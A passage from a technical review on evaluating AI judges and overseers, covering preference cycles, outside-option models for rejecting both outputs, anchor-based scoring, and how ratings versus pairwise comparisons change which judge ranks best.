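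Most of the inconsistency was connected to the order of the responses. On 68 instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on the three closely matched models were inconsistent with any ranking. Swapping the responses changed at least one verdict on 67 of these. The other was among the 217 instructions on which swapping changed no verdicts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own criteria must also produce some cycles, but one case is weak evidence for that.

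GPT-3.5-Turbo was so sensitive to the order of the responses that averaging over both orders left many of its preferences near 50 percent. The researchers suspect that fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, then determined which response it favored in those cases. A judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle, so a low cycle rate does not show that a judge is good.

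How researchers extract a verdict matters as much as which judge they choose. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured intransitivity on 160 prompts with six responses each. The table gives the percentage of intransitive triples with and without the judge explaining its reasoning first.

| Method | GPT-4o, with / without reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, with / without reasoning |
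|---|---|---|
| Compare two responses in both orders and combine the two verdicts | 2.6 / 2.2 | 23.4 / 21.8 |
| Compare two responses in both orders and average the probabilities | 0.7 / 0.3 | 4.0 / 2.3 |
| Rate each response alone, then find which is more likely to have the higher rating | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.0 |

The smaller Llama model was about nine times as intransitive as GPT-4o when measured by verdicts alone. Using the probabilities removed most of the difference, because they show which response the judge leaned toward even when its verdict flips with the order of the responses, which the verdict-only method counts as a tie. Reasoning made both judges slightly more intransitive. It also increased violations from 68 to 153 in Xu and colleagues' test of closely matched models, even though it made verdicts less sensitive to order.

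Cycle rates are a poor guide to accuracy. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports cycles in 4.7 percent of GPT-4o's judgments of long answers, 12.2 percent of Llama 4's and 15.3 percent of Gemini 2.5's, but all three judges agreed with human preferences 68 or 69 percent of the time.

Other recent tests found few cycles. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the two summaries were swapped, and at most 1.7 percent of the remaining triples were cyclic. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had an automated judge compare every pair of 80 texts and found 639 cycles in 82,160 triples, or 0.8 percent. When the judge preferred A to B and B to C, it preferred A to C 98 percent of the time. But its preference for A over C was at least as strong as the other two preferences in only 80 percent of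 cases, so it judged which text was better more reliably than it judged by how much.

### Testing whether noise is enough

The oldest test compares a judge with someone answering at random. For an odd number of outputs, n, the most cycles that a full set of comparisons can contain is (n³ − n)/24. The coefficient of consistency, which *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024) uses to check participants in a study of map labels, is

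ζ = 1 − (observed cycles / maximum possible cycles).

Seven memos form 35 triples, of which at most 14 can be cyclic. Random answers would produce 8.75 cycles on average. An expert with three cycles has a coefficient of 0.79 and clearly does better than chance, but the coefficient does not show whether the three cycles are mistakes.

To test whether noise could explain a judge's cycles, researchers need to know how many cycles noise would produce in a judge who can tell the options apart. They can fit a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's comparisons, simulate a thousand sets of answers from it and count the cycles in each. If the real data contain more cycles than nearly all the simulations, the kind of noise the model assumes is not enough to explain the judge's cycles.

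The direction of the cycles provides another clue. With strengths π, the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is

π_A π_B π_C / [(π_A + π_B)(π_B + π_C)(π_C + π_A)].

Noise is equally likely to produce the reverse cycle. Suppose 40 experts compare the same three memos and eight of them produce a cycle. An even split between the two directions would be unremarkable, but noise alone would make all eight run the same way less than 1 percent of the time. Eight cycles in the same direction would suggest that the experts share a habit of switching criteria, as Tversky's participants did, though the layout could also cause this. If the screen always shows A before B, B before C and C before A, anyone who always picks the first memo shown will produce a cycle, so researchers should randomize the order.

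In a Condorcet cycle, the majority's preferences cycle even though few or none of the individual experts' preferences do. Researchers can detect this only if each expert compares all three pairs.

### Scoring an overseer when cycles remain

One response is to collect a separate preference for each criterion. In the example with three experts, this would give one consistent order for accuracy, another for completeness and a third for clarity, and an overseer could score 100 percent on each. Collecting them takes three times as many judgments, and if the overseer must pick a single memo, someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts. Naming criteria may not prevent every cycle. In Xu and colleagues' test, giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist for each instruction reduced its violations only from 68 to 64.

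Another response is to remove the cycles. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, did this to data for training AI judges. They grouped responses linked by cycles, ranked the responses in each group by number of wins and discarded the comparisons that contradicted the ranking, about 20 percent of the data. For judges trained on all the data, 64.3 percent of responses were in a cycle, compared with 50.5 percent for judges trained on the filtered data. (These figures are high because one cycle can involve many responses, so they aren't comparable with rates per triple.) Randomly discarding 20 percent of the data brought no similar improvement.

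Agreement with people rose much less, from 66.5 to 67.1 percent on about 650 questions. The filtered data made the judges more consistent but hardly more accurate, which only weakly supports the idea that the discarded comparisons were mistakes. In an expert reference, removing cyclic triples would also remove many of the closest pairs and make the test easier. Researchers who remove them should report how many.

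A third option is a statistical model that allows cycles. *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models* (2024), by Yifan Zhang and colleagues, replaces the single score with several numbers per output. In the simplest version, each output has two numbers, x and y, and

log-odds that A beats B = y_A x_B − x_A y_B.

If x is 1 for every output, this reduces to y_A − y_B, which is the Bradley–Terry model. But if the three memos are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.89, each beats the next with probability two-thirds, matching the experts' 2–1 votes.

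Such a model can predict preferences but may not identify a best output. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Rémi Munos and colleagues, describes how to train an AI system without one. The method searches for a policy whose outputs people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. For the three memos, this policy produces each one a third of the time. A policy that always produced A would lose to C two-thirds of the time, but people would prefer the mixture half the time against any of the memos.

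Models that allow cycles have extra parameters, which make it easier to mistake noise for a real cycle, so researchers should test these models on comparisons they did not use for fitting. On Chatbot Arena votes, allowing cycles added almost nothing.

### Mistakes or real preferences?

Wang, Zhang and Choi treat transitivity as generally desirable in a judge, especially since there is no curated collection of genuinely cyclic human preferences to test against. This view is reasonable in practice because a judge with cyclic preferences among three outputs cannot choose the best one. If it compares them in a knockout, the winner depends on which pair it compares first. Evidence from AI judges also links most violations to close comparisons and to the order of the responses, which suggests that these violations are errors.

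But nobody in Condorcet's example makes a mistake. Yu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one response is the most rigorous, another the richest and a third the most vivid. Their filter would still discard some of those preferences as bad data. Wang, Zhang and Choi also accept that a fully general model of preferences has to allow cycles.

Noise is the more plausible explanation when a single judge's preferences form a cycle among outputs of similar quality, and researchers can check this by repeating the comparisons. If each expert is consistent but the majority preferences form a cycle, it is better treated as a real disagreement about criteria. Penalizing an overseer for failing to match all three majority verdicts would then make little sense, because no ranking can match them all. Researchers can score the overseers with and without the cyclic triples. If the highest-scoring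 overseer changes, the result depends on outputs that the experts, as a group, did not rank.

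## When both outputs are bad

Experts can rank a set of outputs consistently and still consider all of them unfit for use. If two memos both give the wrong filing deadline, a lawyer can say which one is better written but should not send either to a client. A plain preference records only which memo is better, so an overseer that approves both can still agree perfectly with the experts' preferences.

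### What comparisons leave out

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their latent scores. Adding a constant c to both scores multiplies every term by e^c, which cancels:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A + c) / [e^(s_A + c) + e^(s_B + c)] = e^(s_A) / [e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)].

Scores of 2 and 1 therefore predict that experts will prefer A 73 percent of the time, and so do scores of −3 and −4. More comparisons would make the estimate of the one-point gap more precise but give no information about c. Each task also has its own constant, so in a reference that covers 30 tasks, the outputs could all be excellent for one task and useless for the next, and the preferences would not show it.

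Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the constant either, so the lenient Overseer X could get a perfect score while accepting two outputs that the experts would have rejected.

The missing information also matters when developers train a model on preferences. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI annotator score responses from 0 to 9 and built three sets of pairs. The better response scored at least 8 in one set, exactly 7 in another and at most 6 in the third. The score gaps within pairs had the same distribution in every set, so a pair scored 9 and 7 in one might correspond to a pair scored 3 and 1 in another. The researchers then trained a small language model on each set with direct preference optimization. The model trained on the high-scoring pairs did 9.35 points better on average than the one trained on the low-scoring pairs, and 17.1 points better on ArenaHard, a benchmark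 of difficult prompts.

He and colleagues suggest that pairs of poor responses add noise. Good responses may also give the model better text to imitate, and the prompts that drew high scores may have differed from those that drew low ones. Requiring high scores helped less when the training recipe already selected pairs with a moderate gap, raising the average benchmark score only from 42.6 to 44.0. Even so, a developer with only the preferences could not have told the useful pairs from the less useful ones.

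### Letting experts reject both outputs

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, recover the constant by adding an outside option, like the "both are bad" vote on Chatbot Arena. Their model works as follows:

1. Each output has a typical value to the judges, and so does rejecting everything. The value of rejection, C, is the acceptance threshold for that task.
2. A judge perceives each of these values with an independent Gumbel error, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and chooses the option that seems best.
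3. Since only differences affect the choice, the model subtracts C from every value. Rejection then has a score of 0, and each output has a score R that measures how far it lies above or below the threshold.
4. For two outputs, the probabilities are

   P(A) = e^(R_A) / [1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)]

   P(reject both) = 1 / [1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)].

The 1 in each formula is e^0, the weight of rejection. The model predicts very different votes for the two pairs that had identical predictions under the Bradley–Terry model.

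| | Scores of 2 and 1 | Scores of −3 and −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts choose A | 66.5% | 4.7% |
| Experts choose B | 24.5% | 1.7% |
| Experts reject both | 9.0% | 93.6% |
| A's share when experts choose a winner | 73% | 73% |

Researchers can now estimate R directly, because it equals the log-odds of choosing an output over rejection. For A in the first pair, R is log(66.5/9.0) = 2.0. A positive R means experts would accept the output more often than not if they saw it alone.

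C can differ from task to task. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about factual questions than creative ones. A score of 0.5 therefore means "slightly better than acceptable" on every task, but outputs with that score on different tasks may otherwise differ in quality.

The model also assumes that a judge's errors for the two outputs are independent, which is doubtful when the outputs are similar. If experts see only one memo, with a score of −1, the model predicts a 27 percent chance that they will accept it. If they see it next to an exact copy, the chance that they will accept one of the two rises to 42 percent, because the copy gets its own random chance of seeming good enough. Rho and Lee acknowledge that such cases need a more complex model.

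Researchers who use an outside option also have to keep rejections in their natural proportion. Suppose experts reject both outputs 10 percent of the time and choose each output 45 percent of the time. If a researcher resamples the votes so that each verdict makes up a third of the data, every fitted score shifts by

log(0.33/0.45) − log(0.33/0.10) ≈ −1.5.

An output with a true score of 1 would then get −0.5 and appear unacceptable. A high share of rejections also shows that the system producing the outputs needs improvement, while a very low share suggests that ordinary comparisons may be enough.

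### Choosing the best of 32 responses

An overseer that picks the best of several responses will always pick one, even if all of them are bad. Scoring more responses can also make it more likely that a bad one is accepted. Suppose that every response to a difficult prompt is unacceptable and that a reward model wrongly passes 2 percent of them by scoring them above zero. With 32 responses, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48 percent.

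Rho and Lee tested this with movie reviews. They trained a very small language model to write positive reviews and gave it the openings of negative ones to continue. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and the researchers treated anything below zero as unacceptable. The judges were all simulated. They chose between two reviews and an outside option, using the classifier's scores with random errors added, and a reward model learned from 10,000 of these choices.

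False acceptances, in which the reward model approved an unacceptable review, rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with the best of 32. The average quality of the selected reviews also rose, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

To reduce false acceptances, the researchers added a guardrail that raises the cutoff as the number of candidates grows. The system writes 16 reviews and accepts the best one if it scores above 0.599. Otherwise, it writes 16 more and accepts the best of all 32 if it scores above 0.748. If none passes, the system can decline to answer. The researchers set each cutoff, τ, with scores from prompts on which the model nearly always failed. If F(r) is the share of those scores at or below r, then for N candidates

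F(τ)^N = F(0).

The best of N bad reviews is then as likely to pass as a single bad review would be with a cutoff of zero.

| | Best of 32, cutoff of zero | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable reviews accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable reviews rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Share of accepted reviews that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Share of acceptable reviews that the system accepted | 95.4% | 65.7% |

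(The text describes 1,000 test prompts, but the reported counts for each method add up to 2,000.)

The guardrail cut false acceptances by 70 percent. It also rejected an additional 474 acceptable reviews, about three for every false acceptance it prevented. That may be a good trade for legal advice that a human lawyer can take over, but a poor one for a tool that drafts routine letters.

The improvement came from the higher cutoffs. A faster version of the system, which accepted the best of the first 16 reviews if it scored above zero, had 225 false acceptances. The outside option showed where zero was, but a cutoff of zero was too low because the reward model made mistakes and had many candidates to choose from.

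Positive sentiment is much easier to define than the quality of a memo, and the simulated judges followed exactly the model the researchers then fitted. But their choices were very noisy. Even when both reviews had the lowest possible score of −1, the judges would have chosen one of them 42 percent of the time. The experiment shows that the method can work under its own assumptions, but not how well it would work with experts.

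### How researchers treat "both are bad"

Some datasets already let annotators reject both responses, but their creators use these votes only to clean the data. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues offered the label "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless, then excluded those votes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger dataset in which three to five annotators judged each pair, and a single vote for this label removed the pair.

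Under that rule, a pair is more likely to be removed when more annotators rate it. If each annotator has a 5 percent chance of using the label on a borderline pair, the pair has a 14 percent chance of removal with three annotators and 23 percent with five. In an expert reference, this rule would remove the cases that best show whether an overseer can recognize bad work.

The label also depends on an absolute rating. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines reserve the label for "egregious issues" and require both responses to have a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. But they describe a response rated 2 as "still usable and helpful in a small way", so one annotator might reject a pair of such responses while another picks a winner, even if they agree about the quality of both.

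Other labels combine reasons for rejection. Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could call a tie if two responses were equally good, or choose "Both bad / cannot judge". The second label covers both wrong answers and items that nobody could judge reliably. If an expert in contract law gives two tax memos this label, researchers can't tell whether the memos are bad or the expert lacks the knowledge to judge them.

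AI judges often have no way to reject both outputs. Visitors to Search Arena, who compare answers from AI systems that search the web, called 20.5 percent of 5,103 single-question comparisons ties between good answers and marked both answers as bad in another 11.4 percent. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) gave the same comparisons to GPT-4.1, which had one tie label for both good and bad pairs and used it for only 4.25 percent of them. Even if people had rejected both answers in all of those ties, GPT-4.1 would still have picked a winner in more than 60 percent of the pairs that people rejected.

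The prompt probably explains much of the low tie rate. It offered only three verdicts (A, B or a tie) and described a tie as two answers that cite the same sources and give nearly identical information, which doesn't fit two answers that are wrong in different ways. The low tie rate is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 failed to notice bad answers, but it shows how a pairwise prompt can hide them. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also scored each answer by the share of relevant facts it contained. That score could show that both answers are poor, but their main analysis left out the pairs that people had rejected.

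### Asking one more question

Experts may reject a pair for reasons other than quality. Health researchers often ask people to choose between two treatments or programs, sometimes with the option of taking neither. In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014) gave 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes the same nine choices between lifestyle programs with and without this option. When they could opt out, 21.6 percent of the patients always did and 22.8 percent never did. Patients opted out more often if they were less educated or if they saw the questions with this option first.

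Many patients may not have wanted a lifestyle program, which is a real preference, but the effect of question order has nothing to do with the programs. Veldwijk and colleagues also cite research showing that people opt out to avoid difficult trade-offs, especially when the options are about equally attractive. Experts could therefore reject two good memos with different strengths because they find the choice hard. Removing the opt-out also causes problems, since people who would rather reject both options tend to pick one at random or choose the safer one.

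One remedy is to ask for a preference first and then ask whether the preferred option is acceptable. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* used this format. Participants chose which of two ways of assessing health apps they would recommend to their organization, then chose between that assessment and none at all. Because the comparison came first, participants could not avoid it by rejecting both options.

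This format also collects more preferences. If experts judge the pair with scores of −3 and −4 a hundred times, only about six of their votes will show which output is better when they have a reject-both option, compared with all hundred when they must pick a winner before they can reject it. But the format may introduce a different bias. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field*, a literature review, warns that people may opt out more often with it and mentions asking the two kinds of question at separate times as a possible solution.

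The follow-up question covers only the winner. If experts reject the winner, they would presumably reject the loser too, but if they accept it, the loser could be acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers therefore can't estimate the share of outputs fit for use by counting accepted winners. If half of all outputs are acceptable and researchers pair them at random, about 75 percent of winners would pass, because three-quarters of the pairs would contain at least one acceptable output. Asking about the loser whenever the winner passes would fix this, but it would require another question.

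### Placing anchors among the outputs

Experts can also judge quality by comparing outputs with anchors, without giving any new ratings. British exam boards have tried this for setting grade boundaries. They ask examiners whether, for example, a script with 63 marks is better than one from last year that earned 62, rather than whether it deserves a B. The examiners don't see the marks. *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) reports 13 trials at the exam board OCR. The boundaries based on comparisons differed from the official ones by between −8 and +8 percent of the available marks, and by −1 percent on average.

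The official boundaries came mainly from statistical methods and may have been wrong themselves, so these differences do not directly measure error. Each exercise took about 30 hours of examiners' time. The designs that required less work used most scripts in only one comparison, which is enough to link two exams but not to judge a particular script. An expert reference for individual memos would need several comparisons of each memo with an anchor.

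One anchor at the acceptance threshold is enough to decide which outputs pass, since an acceptable memo should beat it more often than not. Placing outputs on a rating scale takes two anchors, because the latent scale has neither a fixed zero nor a fixed relationship to rating points. If the low anchor has rating r_L and latent score s_L, and the high anchor has rating r_H and latent score s_H, then

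rating = r_L + (r_H − r_L) × (s − s_L) / (s_H − s_L).

Suppose experts agree that one memo deserves a 2 out of 7 and another a 6. They compare these anchors with four new memos for the same task, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the anchors latent scores of −0.5 and 2.0. The 2.5 latent points between them correspond to 4 rating points, so one latent point equals 1.6 rating points. A new memo with a latent score of 1.0 is 1.5 latent points above the lower anchor, so its rating is 2 + 1.6 × 1.5 = 4.4.

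| Memo | Latent score | Rating | Rating if the high anchor deserved only a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| B | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| D | −0.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Memos A and B pass at an acceptance threshold of 4. Adding 10 to every latent score would not change the ratings, because the anchors' scores would rise by 10 too.

Memo A's rating of 7.4 is off the scale because the formula continues in a straight line beyond the anchors. Researchers could cap the ratings at 7 or use a curve that flattens toward the ends, as the Chinese painting study did. Memo B's result is fragile because B would fail if the experts had overrated the high anchor by one point. The comparisons also have random error. Ten comparisons between a memo and an equally good anchor leave a standard error of 0.63 latent points, which is about one rating point here, so a memo rated 4.4 on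 that evidence could easily belong below 4.

Anchors that are much better or worse than the outputs provide little information, as with any lopsided comparison. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) used more than 850,000 comparisons by an AI judge to test 22 AI models as anchors for ranking other models. Middling models made the best anchors, and the strongest and weakest made the worst. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. An anchor near the threshold is the most informative for deciding what is acceptable, but two anchors close together would give a poor estimate of how many rating points equal one latent point.

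The remedies differ in what they recover and in how much extra work they require.

| Remedy | Preferences between bad outputs | What it shows about quality | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject-both option | Few | Whether the winner passes, or that both outputs fail | Almost none |
| Question after each comparison | All | The same, with less temptation to avoid hard choices | One short question per pair |
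| One anchor at the threshold | All | Whether each output passes | One agreed anchor per task and comparisons with every output |
| Two anchors | All | Each output's approximate rating | Two agreed anchors per task and comparisons with every output |

Comparing each of four memos once with each of two anchors adds eight comparisons to the original six. At the JudgmentBench lawyers' median pace, this raises one expert's time per task from about 12 to 27 minutes, not counting the work of agreeing on the anchors. The follow-up question is probably better if an overseer only has to approve or reject work, while anchors are worth the extra work if researchers also need to know how good the outputs are.

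### The threshold is still an absolute judgment

All these methods depend on someone deciding what is good enough, and their answer can depend on how researchers ask. Health economists face a similar problem when they turn comparisons between health states into scores on which death is 0 and full health is 1. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, asked 299 members of the British public to judge the worst state in a standard health questionnaire, imagining that it affected a ten-year-old child. On a rating scale, 70.2 percent placed this state above death. The share was 41.8 percent when they traded years of life against health, and 32.8 percent when they chose directly between the state and immediate death. Only 36.5 percent of participants were consistent across all three methods.

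Participants found these questions difficult, and lawyers probably have firmer views about memos than most people do about such states. Still, "Would you send this memo to a client?" and "Does this memo deserve at least a 4?" may produce different thresholds. Researchers should ask the question that matches the decision the overseer will make.

Thresholds can also drift, as they did on Chatbot Arena, where "both are bad" votes became more common even for unchanged models. In the outside-option model, raising C by one point lowers every score by one point. Experts would then reject the pair with scores of 2 and 1 about 21 percent of the time instead of 9 percent. They would still prefer A in 73 percent of the comparisons with a winner.

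Anchors keep this drift from changing the scores, but only by preserving the standard experts used when they rated the anchors. If the experts would now give the high anchor a 5 instead of a 6, memo B fails by their current standard even though it passes by the old one.

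## How the choice of reference changes which overseer looks better

Overseers X and Y swapped ranks when the reference changed from preferences to ratings, but their scores were invented to produce this reversal. Researchers have looked for similar reversals with real judges, mostly crowd workers and AI models.

### Ratings and preferences for the same pairs

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early test. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and separately compared them in pairs with the option of calling them equal. Crowd workers did the same for 500 pairs. The researchers then converted the ratings into verdicts, with the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. These verdicts differed from the stated preferences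 on 59.4 percent of the pairs that people judged and 58 percent of those that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. (The paper's introduction has the two figures the wrong way round.)

Most of these disagreements involve a tie.

| Verdicts from ratings and preferences | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

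The "equal" category therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the disagreement between the two formats when people give the feedback, and a larger share when GPT-3.5-Turbo does. But agreement is still poor without that category. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34 percent of the time for people and 38 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, while chance would give 50 percent.

The format may not be the main cause. Thirteen crowd workers gave the ratings and another thirteen gave the preferences, so ordinary disagreement between people also contributed. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement by comparing one worker's preference with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7 percent, compared with 63.1 percent between the ratings and preferences under the same rule, so changing the format lowered agreement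 about as much as changing the person. The comparison is rough because the 63.1 percent figure pools three workers on each side, which should have raised it.

The team also tested whether the format of an evaluation affects which system wins. They trained two reward models, in effect automated overseers, one on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and the other on its preferences. For each of 553 new instructions, each model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Crowd workers then compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how many points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

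| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each format favored the reward model trained on that format. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point lead under ratings is no evidence of an advantage, and the 5.9-point lead under preferences is only about twice its standard error. The result is better described as the preference-trained model losing its lead under ratings than as a reversal. The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator. However, when Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of judgment for HelpSteer2-Preference, the one trained on ratings did just as well on a test that used only comparisons.

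### Why a comparison can magnify tone and length

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features affect pairwise preferences and separate scores differently. Four AI judges, small and large versions of Llama and Qwen, judged pairs of responses from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its factual claims, even wrong ones. When the judges saw the pair again, they reversed about 35 percent of their pairwise preferences but only 9 percent of the verdicts based on scoring each response separately. The large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

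A judge that gives nearly every response a 6 will seldom reverse a verdict, so a low reversal rate could reflect insensitivity. When two responses were built to follow formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85 to 93 percent of the time but called ties in only 2 to 7 percent of pairwise comparisons. Another test, which paired a response that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke at least one of them, suggests that separate scoring did detect real differences. Making the worse response sound assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise preferences, especially when it broke only one or two instructions, but had little effect on the accuracy of separate scores. It is less clear how many of the reversals on MT-Bench were mistakes, because MT-Bench has no answer key and some rewrites may really have been better.

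Direct comparison does better on ordinary material. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses 319 trick pairs, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it, and 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each AI judge chose the right response.

| Judge | Trick pairs, scored separately | Trick pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
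|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 88.5 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

The best judge depends on the test. GPT-4o leads on trick pairs and GPT-4o-mini on ordinary ones. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o is ahead of GPT-4 when they score responses separately and behind when they compare them, though both gaps could be due to chance. On trick pairs, comparing responses instead of scoring them separately lowers accuracy by 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 2 points, or six pairs, for GPT-4o. All these models are old, and current ones may be harder to mislead.

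Part of the explanation is that rounding can hide a small bias that affects pairwise choices. Suppose two memos both deserve a 5, but a confident tone adds 0.2 points to one memo's perceived quality. A judge who rates in whole points gives both a 5. A judge with the same bias who has to choose between them, and makes no random errors, picks the confident memo every time.

This can't explain why a judge would choose a worse memo. If the confident memo deserved a 4 and the judge saw it as a 4.2, it would still lose to a 5. For it to win, the comparison must also change how much weight the judge gives to tone. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge who sees two texts together concentrates on differences that are easy to spot, and they cite psychological research in which people simplified complex choices in this way. In one case they describe, the instruction asked for a single example of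 artificial intelligence. One response described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed uses in medicine, finance and elsewhere. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the list for its breadth.

Judges often notice the fault and choose the faulty response anyway. Of 100 such verdicts examined, 64 accurately described what was wrong with the chosen response. The proposed remedy is to have the judge analyze each response alone, then compare the two using both analyses. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trick pairs from 68.0 to 78.1 percent. Analyses written with both responses in view raised it only to 68.7 percent, so nearly all of the gain came from analyzing them separately. On MT-Bench, however, the method lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 67.2 to 64.1 percent.

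This evidence all concerns AI judges and may not carry over to experts. A lawyer who knows what a memo must contain may check for it whether rating one memo or comparing two. In JudgmentBench, length was associated with much of the lawyers' preference for the intended winners, but nobody tested whether length would have affected their ratings less. Seeing two outputs together can also help experts. Professional translators marked the same error in both translations more consistently when they saw the translations together.

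### When more than one answer is reasonable

Experts usually have to give a single rating or preference, even when they consider several reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead researchers to choose the wrong AI judge, because people and AI models may choose differently among the reasonable answers.

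Suppose experts judge whether 100 memos are acceptable, and 60 of the memos are clear cases. The other 40 are borderline: every expert thinks either answer is reasonable, but says "unacceptable" when forced to choose. Overseer J is right about all 60 clear memos and accepts all 40 borderline ones. Overseer K is right about only 45 of the clear memos but rejects all the borderline ones.

| What the experts provide | Agreement with J | Agreement with K |
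|---|---|---|
| One forced answer | 60% | 85% |
| Every answer they consider reasonable | 100% | 85% |

Forced answers favor K, which makes 15 clear mistakes, over J, which makes none. Adding experts would not help if they all resolve doubt the same way. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that differences in how people and AI judges resolve doubt often distorted the choice of judge more than people's careless errors did. Careless errors tend to lower every judge's score, whereas a habit of resolving doubt in one direction favors the judges that share it.

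Forced answers alone cannot show how common such doubt is. An earlier version of the work illustrated this with online comments that people had labeled for toxicity. Some people had chosen a combined option, "not toxic or hard to say", and nobody knew what share of them would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. Either judge could look better on the same labels, depending on that share. If it was zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's filtering decisions on 61 percent of comments and Mistral Small on 6 percent. If it was 30 percent, Claude matched them on 55 percent and Mistral on 84 percent.

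The final version covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, the judge chosen by its agreement with forced-choice ratings performed 31 percent worse than the one chosen using ratings in which raters could mark every reasonable option.

Preferences have the same problem. An expert torn between a thorough memo and a clear one could mark both "A is better" and "B is better" as reasonable. An overseer would then not lose credit for preferring either memo, and the pair would be distinguished from two memos that are equally good.

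### Good order, badly placed scores

Comparisons can also appear better because of how researchers convert them into scores. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the abstracts of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The model either rated each paper from 1 to 10 or compared papers in pairs, and the researchers converted the comparisons into Elo scores. The reference was the human reviewers' average score, with 6 or more counting as acceptance.

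| Measure | Separate ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with reviewers, 232 papers | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Share of papers below 6 that the AI also put below 6, 232 papers | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Kappa for acceptance, all 11,513 papers, cutoff of 6 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Kappa for acceptance, all 11,513 papers, adjusted cutoffs | 0.112 | 0.079 |

Ratings and comparisons ordered the papers about equally well. Comparisons seemed much better at identifying weak papers because GPT-4o-mini rated 97 percent of papers between 6 and 8, so almost none fell below the cutoff.

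To separate the effect of how each method ordered the papers from the effect of where its scores fell, Huang and Zhou gave each method its own cutoff, set to reject 59.5 percent of papers, as the reviewers' scores did. With these cutoffs, the ratings agreed with the reviewers slightly better than the comparisons did (95 percent interval for the difference in kappa, 0.006 to 0.058). Changing the cutoffs does not change the order of the papers, so the comparisons' earlier advantage must have come from where the scores fell.

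That placement came partly from how the researchers rescaled the Elo scores. These scores have no fixed position on a scale of 1 to 10, so the researchers set the lowest to 1 and the highest to 10 and scaled the rest to fit between them. If every paper in a batch had been excellent, the same procedure would still have given the lowest-scoring one a 1. The 66.4 percent figure therefore does not show that GPT-4o-mini could recognize an unacceptable paper.

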